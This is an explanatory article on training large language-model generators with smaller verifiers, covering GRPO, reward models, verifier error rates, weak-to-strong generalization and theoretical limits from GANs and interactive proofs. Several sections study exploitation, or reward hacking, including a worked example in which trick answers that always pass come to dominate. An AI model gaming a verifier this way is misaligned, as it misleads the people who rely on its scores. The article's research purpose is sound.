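# Training a large generator with a small verifier: choosing sizes, counting costs, and whether the verifier limits what the generator learns

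## The two models, their roles and what a limit would mean

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A short program can do the scoring when a maths problem has a known result or when code comes with tests. Many tasks have no such program, so developers use another language model instead. The model being trained is the *generator*, and the model that scores its answers is the *verifier*. Papers on reinforcement learning call the generator the policy, and papers on prover-verifier games, in which one model has to convince another, call it the prover. Other names for the verifier are reward model, judge and grader.

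The verifier reads every answer the generator writes during training, often many for each problem, so developers have a reason to keep it small. But a small verifier may make more mistakes, which could stop the generator from improving or teach it to write wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, gave an early sign that the verifier can be smaller than the generator. They sampled 100 solutions to each grade-school maths problem, ranked them with a trained verifier and kept the top one. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suspected that the verifier often used fairly coarse heuristics, which are good enough for picking from 100 finished solutions but worked less well for picking from very many. With a 6-billion-parameter verifier,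 accuracy rose up to about 400 samples per problem and then began to fall, probably because a wider search turns up more wrong solutions that fool the verifier. Training is a harder test for the verifier than picking, because the generator changes in response to the scores.

### One training step

A common training method is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The generator writes a group of G answers to one problem; *DeepSeekMath* used 64. The verifier gives answer *i* a reward rᵢ, in the simplest case 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. GRPO then turns each reward into an *advantage*, a measure of how the answer did against the rest of its group:

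Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the group has eight answers and the verifier accepts three. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each accepted answer gets an advantage of +1.29 and each rejected answer −0.77. The update changes the generator's parameters θ in proportion to

(1/G) Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

where π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the generator writes answer yᵢ to problem x, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. In words: accepted answers become more likely and rejected ones less likely, each by an amount that depends on its advantage. The full method adds two brakes, a clipping rule that discourages very large changes in a single update and a penalty for drifting far from a reference copy of the generator.

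If the verifier accepts all eight answers, or rejects all eight, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from the problem. The calculation uses only the verifier's verdicts, so if one of the three accepted answers is wrong, it gets the same +1.29 as the two correct ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, note that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers.

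### Forms of verifier

The usual verifier in training on human preferences is a scalar reward model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers usually build one. They take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of an answer into a single number, the score r. They then train it on pairs of answers in which a person preferred one to the other. The model's probability that the chosen answer beats the rejected one is σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ is the logistic function, and training raises that probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a score of 2.3 means nothing by itself. For tasks with right and wrong answers, developers can instead train on labels of "correct" and "incorrect" (an outcome reward model) or have the model score each step of the reasoning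 (a process reward model).

A generative verifier writes its verdict as text. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained verifiers with standard next-token prediction, which let them reason about a solution before judging it and made it possible to combine several sampled judgments by voting. Generative verifiers are slower than scalar models because they generate text token by token, while a scalar model reads the answer in one pass. *Trust but Verify!* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025), a survey of verifier designs, describes score-giving verifiers as lightweight but narrow in domain, and generative ones as better at complex checking.

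Verification is far easier when the verifier is also given the reference answer. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained generators of 4B to 14B parameters with a 1.5B verifier that takes the question, the reference answer and the generator's short final answer, and checks whether the two answers are equivalent. In one example, the reference is "4.9 J" and the generator's answer is "4.9 N·m". The units are equivalent, but a rule-based checker rejects the answer, while the 1.5B model accepts it. Recognising that two answers match takes much less ability than finding the flaw in a solution without an answer key, so this result is weak evidence that a 1.5B verifier is enough when there is no reference answer. Verifier size can still matter when there is one. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) tried verifiers from 1.5B to 120B and concluded that a strong verifier becomes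 highly important when the answers are hard to compare.

### The critic

Some training methods use another model that is easy to confuse with the verifier. PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older algorithm than GRPO, trains a *critic* alongside the generator. The critic reads the problem and a partly written answer, and predicts the reward the finished answer will receive. PPO then credits the generator for doing better than this prediction, whereas GRPO credits it for doing better than the group's average.

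An error in the verifier changes what the generator earns reward for, but an error in the critic does not. When the critic serves purely as a baseline, subtracting its prediction, which depends only on the text so far, leaves the expected update unchanged. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) derives this standard result. A good critic makes the updates less noisy, though a poor one may not. Many PPO set-ups also use the critic's predictions in place of part of the observed reward, and then its errors can bias the update. The two models are usually treated differently because of their different roles. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that developers freeze the reward model so that the objective stays fixed, and keep retraining the critic so that its predictions follow the changing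 generator.

*DeepSeekMath* dropped the critic because it is usually about as large as the generator, and because accurate predictions at every token are hard to learn when the reward arrives only at the last one. In practice, the two roles overlap. The verifier of Cobbe and colleagues predicted correctness after every token, which they likened to a critic's job, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes a way to train a reward model that can later serve as the critic too. Still, the distinction matters when a report says that a small model "guided" a large one. The 0.6B models in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) guided larger generators as critics, so that result is little evidence about small verifiers.

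### Frozen verifiers and co-training

A *frozen verifier* keeps the same parameters throughout the generator's training. In *co-training*, developers update both models within one training process, in turns or at once. They may update the verifier because it otherwise has to judge different answers from those it learned from. *DeepSeekMath* uses an iterative version of GRPO because the old reward model may no longer be able to supervise the improved generator. The developers sampled new answers from the current generator, continued training the reward model on them with 10% of older data mixed in, and then resumed training the generator. Two rounds of this improved results significantly, especially the first.

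Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) alternated more strictly between training the two models in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. In each round they trained a fresh verifier on solutions from the generators of all earlier rounds, then trained a fresh generator using that verifier's scores. Only the mixture of training solutions changed between rounds.

Co-training requires a source of correct labels for the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues used the known answers to their maths problems, and *DeepSeekMath* took the labels for its reward model from a rule that checked final answers. A developer without such labels can still use a frozen verifier, but has no obvious data to update it on. Evidence about verifier size from frozen verifiers may not apply to co-trained ones. Updates could correct some of the errors that a small frozen verifier would keep making, but a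 small verifier might be unable to learn the corrections.

### Two ways of stating size, and the InstructGPT example

The best-known early case of a small verifier training a large generator is InstructGPT, OpenAI's adaptation of its language model GPT-3 to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, whose work included ranking alternative answers to the same prompt. They used these rankings to train one verifier, a reward model with 6B parameters, which they then used to train generators of 1.3B, 6B and 175B parameters. The *size ratio*, the verifier's size divided by the generator's, was about 1 to 29 for the largest generator and more than 4 to 1 for the smallest.

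A 175B reward model could reach a lower validation loss, meaning that it could predict the rankings somewhat better, but its training was less stable. This made it a worse starting point for the critic, which was initialised from the reward model. A reward model and a critic of 175B each would also have needed much more compute. In preliminary experiments, 6B reward models trained stably over a wide range of learning rates and led to equally strong generators. Using the same reward model for every generator also meant that any differences in their results had to come from the generators themselves.

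The "equally strong" claim rests on those preliminary experiments and on a task with noisy labels. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training group about 70% of the time. With labels this noisy, a better reward model may not have produced measurably better results. InstructGPT is good evidence that a ratio of 1 to 29 can work for human preferences, but much weaker evidence that it can work for mathematics or code, where an answer is either right or wrong.

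That ratio compares parameters, but other work compares *pretraining compute*, the total computation used to train a model before any fine-tuning. It is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text. In their main experiments, Kirchner and colleagues used a verifier with a thousandth of the generator's pretraining compute. If both models were trained on the same amount of text, the verifier would have a thousandth of the generator's parameters. If the amount of text grew in proportion to the parameters, compute would grow with the square of the parameter count, and the verifier would have about one thirty-second of the generator's parameters, close to InstructGPT's ratio. The same 1-to-1,000 ratio can therefore describe two very different pairs of models, so it is of little use unless its unit is stated.

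### Counting a verifier's errors

Size matters here only through the mistakes that come with it. To count those, someone needs a better source of truth than the verifier: executed tests, known answers or a stronger judge. Such a *reference evaluator* measures true quality and never supplies the training reward. Suppose it finds 400 correct answers among 1,000 from the generator, and the verifier's verdicts fall out like this:

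| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Incorrect answers | 90 | 510 | 600 |

The *true-positive rate* is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, here 360/400 = 0.90. The *false-positive rate* is the share of incorrect answers that it accepts, here 90/600 = 0.15. *Youden's J* is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, here 0.75. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. When J is 0, the verifier accepts correct and incorrect answers at the same rate, so its verdicts give no information about correctness. When J is below 0, it accepts incorrect answers at a higher rate than correct ones. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory in which the sign of J determines whether training improves the generator or makes it worse.

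Plain accuracy is a poor substitute for J. A verifier that rejected everything would judge 600 of these 1,000 answers correctly, but its J would be 0 and it would be useless for training. J also stays the same when the mix of correct and incorrect answers changes, as long as the two rates don't change. If only 100 of the 1,000 answers were correct, the verifier in the table would accept 90 correct answers and 135 incorrect ones, so most of the reward would go to incorrect answers. A correct answer would still be six times as likely to pass as an incorrect one, and the comparison within the group would still favour it on average.

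A scalar reward model has such rates only once someone sets a score threshold for accepting answers, and each threshold gives a different pair. You also can't tell from the rates whether the errors are random or follow a pattern that the generator can learn to produce. *Exploitation* occurs when the generator learns such a pattern and gains reward through answers that the reference evaluator rejects.

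### Three claims behind the word "ceiling"

People who call the verifier a ceiling may mean that the generator cannot become better at the task than the verifier is. There is good evidence against this as a general rule. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned large models on labels from small ones and measured the *performance gap recovered*:

(large model trained on weak labels − small model) / (large model trained on true labels − small model)

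If the small model scores 60%, and the large one scores 70% after training on the small model's labels and 80% after training on true labels, the large model has recovered half the gap and the value is 0.5. Any value above 0 means the student outperforms its supervisor. On language-understanding tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap, and nearly 80% with an extra training term that rewarded confident predictions. Recovery was much lower when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people preferred. These students imitated fixed labels, though, rather than searching for answers that a verifier would accept, so they had no opportunity to exploit one.

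A weaker claim is that the generator ends up worse than it would have with a perfect verifier. This is compatible with the previous paragraph, because a student can outperform its supervisor and still recover only half the gap. Gupta and Joshi list a reinforcement learning example in which training with a 4B verifier levelled off at a best reward of 0.704, compared with 0.871 for a 30B verifier. The 30B verifier was presumably imperfect too, so the full shortfall may be larger. The term *verifier ceiling* fits this case if it means a level of true quality that the generator cannot pass with a given verifier but would pass with a better one. Showing that such a ceiling exists takes at least two training runs with different verifiers and a reference evaluator to compare them, because a verifier's own scores can keep rising after true quality has stalled.

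Alternatively, the verifier may slow the generator's learning without limiting what it eventually learns. Rad and colleagues call this the difference between rate and fate, and their theory predicts only a slower rate as long as J stays above 0. But Gupta and Joshi found that under a fixed training budget, random errors that mostly slow learning also lower the final accuracy. A generator that is still improving can therefore have the same score when the budget runs out as one that has reached its limit. Telling them apart requires a longer run with the same verifier, or a restart from the last checkpoint with a better one.

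## What a verifier's size can limit in principle

A longer training run can show whether a particular verifier limits what a particular generator learns. A proof could answer that question for every pair of a given size, but existing proofs support different answers. In image generation, a verifier with too few parameters provably cannot detect that the generator produces only a small part of the range of images it should. In complexity theory, a verifier with little computing power can provably check the claims of a prover with unlimited computing power. These results are compatible because they concern different failures and rest on different assumptions.

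### What a small discriminator cannot notice

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator that produces images and a *discriminator* that learns to score real images high and generated ones low. The generator learns to produce images that score higher, and the two models improve in turns until the discriminator can do no better than guess. This is co-training with the discriminator as verifier. No one has to label the images by hand, because the developer already knows which ones are real.

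Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, asked what the generator has learned by the time the discriminator can only guess. They measured the distance between two distributions of images, μ and ν, by the best discriminator D of a given size:

d(μ, ν) = max over D of | average of D(x) under μ − average of D(x) under ν |

When d is close to zero, no discriminator of that size can tell μ from ν. Now let μ be the distribution of real images, draw m images from it at random, and consider a generator that only ever outputs those m images, with equal probability. Arora and colleagues proved that for discriminators with p parameters, this generator's distance from the real distribution is almost certainly at most ε if

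m ≥ c · p · log(p/ε) / ε²

where c is a constant. (The full bound has further factors for the range of the scores and for how fast they change with the parameters.) The number of different real images doesn't appear in the formula. There could be infinitely many, and a generator with m of them would still pass. With a million parameters and an ε of 0.1, m comes to about 1.6 billion times c, and doubling p roughly doubles it.

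The proof is a covering argument. For any one discriminator, the average score on m random images is close to the average over all real images, just as a poll of random voters comes close to the election result. The chance of a large error shrinks exponentially with ε²m. There are infinitely many discriminators with p parameters, but the proof assumes that a small change in the parameters changes the scores only slightly, so a finite grid of parameter settings can stand in for all of them. The number of grid points grows roughly like exp(p log(p/ε)). Multiplying this number by the chance of a large error for one discriminator gives an upper limit on the chance that any discriminator on the grid has a large error. This product becomes tiny once m exceeds the bound. A discriminator between grid points gives almost the same scores as the nearest one on the grid, so its average score on the m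 images is also close to its average over all real images.

The same m images therefore fool every discriminator with p parameters. Retraining the discriminator doesn't help, because it only changes the parameter values and the proof already covers the new ones. Arora and colleagues note that the proof also holds when the discriminator can take many more samples from the real distribution, because it is limited by its capacity.

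The theorem limits only the coverage and diversity of the generator's output. All m images are real, and the discriminator fails only to detect that the other real images are missing. In mathematics, the equivalent would be a generator that writes the same correct solution every time, which most developers would count as a success. The theorem also applies when the discriminator is the generator's only source of information about the target. A language model has already learned from its pretraining text, and the penalty for drifting from the reference copy keeps it near that starting point even where the verifier gives no guidance.

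One lesson carries over to correctness. If every verifier of a given size confuses a certain kind of wrong answer with correct ones, retraining at that size will not remove the error. But the theorem gives no way to tell whether such answers exist for a particular task and size.

### Diversity in trained image generators

According to the theorem, a low-diversity generator could pass, but real training might never produce one. In *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, Arora and Zhang (2017) tested for this in practice using the birthday paradox. Among 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible birthdays. Similarly, a generator with N equally likely images will probably repeat itself within about √N samples. They generated a batch of images, used a program to find the 20 most similar pairs, and checked those pairs by eye for near-duplicates.

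In the test, a DCGAN (a standard design at the time) trained on more than 200,000 celebrity photographs produced duplicates in at least half of its batches of about 400 faces. This suggests it could generate no more than about 400² = 160,000 distinct faces. The generator was not simply memorising its training photographs. A different design, ALI, needed batches of 1,000 before duplicates became as common, which suggests about a million distinct faces. Its discriminator was roughly the same size as DCGAN's, so discriminator size was not the only thing that affected the variety of faces.

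Arora and Zhang then trained DCGANs with eight discriminators of increasing width, keeping the other settings fixed. Diversity grew almost linearly with the discriminator's size, as the theorem had suggested it might, and then levelled off, possibly because extra width no longer added useful capacity without extra depth. This was, as they said, a "crude first test", since it used one architecture and one dataset, and duplicates were judged by eye.

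Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, conjectured that low diversity may come from poor optimisation rather than limited discriminator capacity, because a well-trained discriminator can often tell a GAN's images from real ones. Their main result is an exception to the capacity limit. The generator in the theorem outputs a finite list of images, but many generator designs can't produce such a list, and a discriminator doesn't need to detect outputs its generator can't produce. For generators that produce Gaussian distributions, Bai and colleagues proved that a discriminator with a single layer is enough. For a family of invertible neural networks, a specially designed discriminator with one more layer than the generator is enough. Both results assume that the real distribution belongs to the generator's family, which nobody can check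 for photographs or written proofs, but they show that parameter count alone doesn't determine the limit.

Recent GANs also give mixed evidence. They are usually judged by FID, which measures the distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) reports that enlarging either the generator or the discriminator improved FID, but enlarging the discriminator helped notably more. The paper describes performance as "effectively bottlenecked" by the discriminator, since the generator learns only through its feedback. Yet *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (2026) reports that a 960M-parameter generator trained with a discriminator of only 96M parameters reached an FID of 1.56, a record for generators that produce an image in one step. That discriminator also learned to match the features of DINOv2, a frozen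 pretrained image model, so the 1-to-10 size ratio understates the knowledge behind its feedback. With a 261M generator, a larger discriminator improved FID from 5.11 to 4.28 after 12 passes through the data. A discriminator a tenth of the generator's size can therefore support excellent results, though a larger one would probably improve them.

### How a weak verifier can check a stronger prover

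Complexity theorists study a much more lopsided pair. In an *interactive proof*, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true. The verifier can use random numbers but must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its work grows only moderately with the length of the claim. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, give the standard definition, which has two requirements:

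- *Completeness:* if the claim is true, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − ε_c.
- *Soundness:* if the claim is false, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − ε_s, whatever the prover does.

The two errors must add up to less than 1, which means that Youden's J, from the previous section, stays above 0 against every possible prover, including one designed with full knowledge of how the verifier works.

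Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that the problems that have interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The result is usually written IP = PSPACE. Researchers believe PSPACE contains many problems that the verifier could not solve alone.

A small example illustrates the central technique, called the sum-check protocol. The prover claims that the values of g(x, y) = x + y + 2xy add up to 6 when x and y each run over 0 and 1. All arithmetic is modulo the prime 101. The verifier's task is to check this claim without computing the sum itself.

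1. The prover sends a formula for the sum over y alone, with x left open: s(x) = 4x + 1. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) = 1 + 5 = 6, as claimed.
2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 7. Since s(7) = 29, the prover must now show that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 29.
3. The prover sends t(y) = 15y + 7 as its formula for g(7, y). The verifier checks that t(0) + t(1) = 7 + 22 = 29.
4. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 3, and computes g(7, 3) = 52 itself. This matches t(3) = 52, so it accepts.

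Suppose the prover had claimed a total of 7. To pass step 1, it would have to send a false line in place of 4x + 1. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the false line gives the right value for at most one of the 101 possible choices of x. For any other choice, the prover has to defend another false claim in step 3, where the same limit applies. The chance that the verifier misses the false total is therefore at most 2 in 101, and a larger prime makes it smaller.

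The verifier saves no work when there are only two variables, but with 50 variables the prover has to compute a sum of about 10¹⁵ terms, and the verifier can detect a wrong result with only 50 short rounds and one evaluation of g.

IP = PSPACE therefore refutes any general law that a verifier must match the computing power of the model it checks. It is much weaker evidence about a small language model that marks solutions. The protocol works because the claim is an exact formula, the verifier computes without error, and the prover has to commit to each line before it sees the next random number. In ordinary training, a learned verifier reads one finished answer, with no further exchange. Hammond and Adam-Day list what a verifier can check under different protocols when the players are ideal. When the prover sends a single message, as in the learned prover-verifier game that Kirchner and colleagues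 used, the verifier can check only problems in NP, whose solutions have short, easily checked proofs. Many rounds with one prover raise the limit to PSPACE, and a second prover raises it further.

The guarantee can also fail when the verifier is learned. Hammond and Adam-Day constructed a decision problem that has a valid single-message protocol, and showed that an equilibrium of the corresponding training game is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid protocol. Two models can therefore reach a point where further training improves neither of them, even though the verifier is not sound. Part of the difficulty is that developers usually train a verifier to make few errors on average, while soundness depends on how it handles the worst answer any prover could find.

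### Is checking easier than solving?

Those who expect small verifiers to work usually rely on a looser version of the same idea, the *generation-verification gap*, which says that recognising a good answer takes a simpler rule than producing one. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses this gap to explain a puzzle about training on human preferences. A developer can fine-tune the generator directly on the preference data (offline training), or first train a reward model on the same data and then use it to score new answers from the generator (online training). Training a reward model can't add information about what people prefer, and it may lose some. The paper proves that both methods produce the same generator if optimisation is exact and the reward models and generators can represent the same set of reward functions.

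In their experiments, however, the online route performed better. They trained models from the Pythia family to summarise posts, using the same preference data, starting checkpoint and optimiser for both routes. In the online version, the generator wrote 25 summaries per post, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became its new training pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online win rate was roughly 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when they trained on smaller fractions of the data. They also tested other explanations for the gap. For instance, nearly tripling the number of prompts for the online stage barely changed the result, so the quantity of new samples was probably not the cause.

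Their own explanation is that neural networks need fewer examples to learn simpler rules. If a simple rule separates good summaries from bad ones, the reward model can learn it from limited data. Reinforcement learning then needs to search only among generators that are optimal for some simple rule, a much smaller set than all generators. Learning the reward model requires data, while searching for a matching generator requires only computation. They proved that, under further assumptions, including that this search loses nothing, the result is the same as fitting the preference data directly within that smaller set.

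Swamy and colleagues tested the explanation on two tasks where checking should be no easier than solving. If the explanation is right, online training should have no advantage on them. In the first task, the generator wrote two-word summaries, and online training improved the win rate by at most about 1 percentage point. In the second, they replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written reference summary reappears in the generator's summary in the same order. A verifier can't compute this score without knowing the reference summary, and a generator that knew the reference could copy it. Online training gave no improvement on this task.

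However, the argument concerns the simplicity of the rule, not the size of the network that learns it. In the main experiments, the reward model and the generator were the same size. The evidence on size comes from a separate comparison, in which reward models picked the best of N summaries. A reward model much smaller than the generator did almost exactly as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one brought no discernible improvement. That supports small verifiers for summaries, but the reward models were frozen and only picked from finished answers. The generator never trained on their scores, so it could not learn their weaknesses.

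Checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. Computer scientists widely believe that some problems are easy to check and hard to solve, but this claim, that P differs from NP, is unproved and concerns specially defined problems. Small changes to a question can remove the verifier's advantage. It can check that a delivery route is shorter than 100 km by adding up the distances, but checking that no shorter route exists may take as much work as the generator did. Factual questions are also difficult because, without a reference answer, a verifier must have stored a person's date of birth to judge whether the generator got it right, and small models store fewer facts. Developers should therefore consider whether checking is easier than solving for each task and for the exact form of the answer.

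Developers can sometimes widen the gap by having the verifier check one step at a time. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) proved that a learned step-by-step verifier can turn a weak generator into a reliable system. For example, a generator that gets each step right half the time will complete a 20-step solution about once in a million tries. With a perfect verifier and up to ten attempts at each step, the success rate rises to about 98%. The proof allows for an imperfect verifier. Balcan and colleagues derived limits on the system's errors from the number of mistakes the verifier makes while it learns, counting bad steps it accepts separately from good steps it rejects. Accepting a bad step is usually worse because later steps build on it, while rejecting a good one often just means another attempt.

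Their verifier improves the combined system's answers without retraining the generator. The result requires the generator to have at least a small chance of producing a correct next step, and the verifier to receive feedback on where each faulty solution first goes wrong. Most importantly for size, the set of verifiers that the learning method can choose from must contain one that judges every step correctly. Arora and colleagues proved their limit for the opposite situation, in which no discriminator in the set can make the distinction that matters. In both theories, parameter count matters only because a small verifier fails when no model of its size can represent the distinction it needs. Nobody knows how to calculate whether this is the case for a language model and a realistic task.

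### Weak labels and weak scores

Without such a calculation, the closest large-scale evidence comes from weak-to-strong generalization, in which a large model learns from a small model's labels. Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The share of the performance gap that the large models recovered depended heavily on the task:

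| Task | Gap recovered with plain fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language-understanding datasets | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors; often above 50% for the largest students | Recovery rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors; can exceed 40% when the models are close in size | Recovery falls |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | Usually about 10%; almost never above 20% | Little improvement |

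Burns and colleagues suggest that pretraining has already taught the student much of what it needs, and that the weak labels only indicate which task to perform. Consistent with this, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students. But students still learned some of these errors. On the preference task, when the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before the end of the first pass through the data. With unlimited data, a student that fitted the labels perfectly would reproduce its supervisor's errors and perform no better than the supervisor.

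Later work has mostly confirmed that the supervisor's quality matters. In *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024), recovery on an image-recognition benchmark fell steadily as the supervisor became weaker relative to the student. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's error and traces the main limits to the weak model and the training objective. The practical advice is to use a weak model that generalises well and has accurate confidence levels, and to avoid training the student for too long. The standard experiment is still the comparison that Burns and colleagues introduced, as described in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025).

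The student in the preference experiment was itself a reward model, so the 10% figure measures how well a large verifier learns from a small verifier's labels. It suggests that developers can't cheaply obtain a good large verifier this way. It does not measure how good a generator becomes when a small verifier scores its answers. Burns and colleagues state that they did not study the reinforcement learning step.

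Errors spread differently in reinforcement learning than in the labelling experiments. In those experiments, the small model labels a fixed set of examples. A mistake it makes on 1% of them affects 1% of the labels, and the student's own knowledge may outweigh it. In reinforcement learning, the generator writes the examples. When the verifier accepts a wrong answer, the generator becomes more likely to produce it, so the answer appears more often in the next batch and earns more reward.

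A simplified calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose that 40% of a generator's answers are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of those. Another 1% are wrong but use a trick that always passes, and the verifier rejects all the rest. This verifier is good by the previous section's measure, with a J of about 0.88. If each round of training multiplies the probability of each kind of answer by its acceptance rate, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1, the ratio of trick answers to correct ones grows by about 11% per round. After 35 rounds the two are equally common, and after 70 rounds about 98% of the answers use the trick.

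In real training, the penalty for drifting from the reference copy slows the process, and co-training might teach the verifier to reject the trick before it spreads. If the verifier accepted the trick less often than correct answers, the same rule would make the trick disappear. So the outcome depends on whether the verifier accepts any kind of wrong answer more often than correct ones, even if that kind is rare at first.

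## Measuring the verifier's errors and predicting their effect

A developer can look for such errors before training starts by having a reference evaluator label a sample of the generator's answers and running the verifier once over the same sample. The theory of Rad and colleagues then predicts from the measured J whether training will help. The prediction works well for random errors but can fail badly when the errors follow a pattern, even if J is high.

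### Sampling, labelling and counting

1. Take the generator that you are going to train and sample about eight answers to each of a few hundred training problems, with the prompt and sampling temperature planned for training.
2. Label every answer with the reference evaluator.
3. Run the verifier on the same answers, with the prompt, acceptance threshold and output limit that it will have in training. Count the answers for which it gives no usable verdict.
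4. Rank the problems by their share of correct answers, split them into four equal groups, and calculate both rates and J for each group.

Step 4 matters because GRPO only compares answers to the same problem. Suppose a verifier accepts every answer to an easy problem and rejects every answer to a hard one. There are equally many of each, and the generator gets 90% of its answers right on easy problems and 10% on hard ones. The verifier then accepts 90% of all correct answers and 10% of all wrong ones, so its overall J is 0.8. But the generator learns nothing, because all the verdicts on any one problem are the same. J is 0 when calculated separately for easy and hard problems.

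The sample also has to be large enough to estimate J precisely. For the verifier in the first section's table, with 400 correct and 600 incorrect answers, the usual 95% margin of error on J is about ±0.04. That margin assumes the answers are independent, but errors on the same problem tend to occur together. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to one problem. At that correlation, 1,000 answers to 125 problems carry about as much information as 210 independent ones, and the margin roughly doubles. Adding problems therefore reduces the margin more than adding answers per problem.

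Rare errors are harder to rule out. If one kind of wrong answer never appears in a sample of 600 independent wrong answers, it could still make up as much as 0.5% of all wrong answers.

The reference evaluator also makes mistakes, which distort the verifier's measured error rates. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that at least 16% of a set of maths answers earlier researchers had labelled incorrect were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the answer key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program failed to recognise the same answer in a different notation. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. If 16% of the answers labelled "incorrect" are really correct, its measured false-positive rate is about 19% instead of 5%. It is worth reading a few dozen of the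 disagreements between verifier and reference by hand before trusting either.

### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect

Using error rates from a public benchmark or an earlier project instead of sampling can give wrong estimates. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed why in *Variation in Verification*. They used each of 15 models (GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2B to 72B parameters) as both generator and verifier. Every model wrote 64 answers to each of about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about texts. Every verifier then judged eight answers per problem from each generator, half of them correct where possible, without seeing the reference answer. The verifiers were general chat models with no special training for the task, and they reasoned in writing before giving a verdict.

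The verifiers caught far fewer errors when the generator was stronger. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B, a model less than half its size. J cannot be higher than the share of wrong answers that the verifier rejects, so it was at most 0.17 on Qwen3-32B's answers. Zhou and colleagues found that weak generators more often contradict themselves or make other obvious errors, while strong ones tend to make a mistake early, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

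Problem difficulty mainly affected how often verifiers rejected correct answers. Gupta and Joshi quote figures from the same experiments showing that verifiers rejected 0.6% of correct answers in the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% in the hardest. The verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared results. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections involved a mistake in the verifier's own solution.

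More capable verifiers were usually better, but this also depended on the problems. On maths problems that the 15 models solved 40% to 50% of the time, the verifier's accuracy rose steadily with its own ability to solve problems. On problems that the models solved 10% to 30% of the time, balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of correct answers accepted and wrong answers rejected) levelled off at around 0.65, which corresponds to a J of 0.3.

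Zhou and colleagues also used verifiers to filter answers, and compared GPT-4o with the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o's advantage shrank on very easy problems, on very hard ones, and when the generator was strong. This only weakly supports choosing the small verifier, because in those cases filtering with either one raised accuracy by at most about 10 points.

The generator also becomes stronger during training, so J may fall. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest this but don't prove it, because they compared separate models, not checkpoints of one model. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates on the generator's own answers at the start and end of training, and testing model verifiers with answers designed to fool them.

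### From error rates to learning

Rad and colleagues derived their result about J by following a single problem through many GRPO updates. Here p is the probability that the generator answers the problem incorrectly, and TPR and FPR are the verifier's true and false positive rates.

**The average reward.** This is the probability that the verifier accepts an answer:

q = (1 − p)·TPR + p·FPR = TPR − J·p

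The reward is always 0 or 1, so its standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)).

**The advantages.** GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. On average, this gives

- a correct answer: (TPR − q)/σ = J·p/σ
- a wrong answer: (FPR − q)/σ = −J·(1 − p)/σ

For the verifier in the first section's table, with p = 0.6, TPR = 0.90 and FPR = 0.15, a correct answer gets +0.90 on average and a wrong answer gets −0.60. The difference between the two averages is always J/σ.

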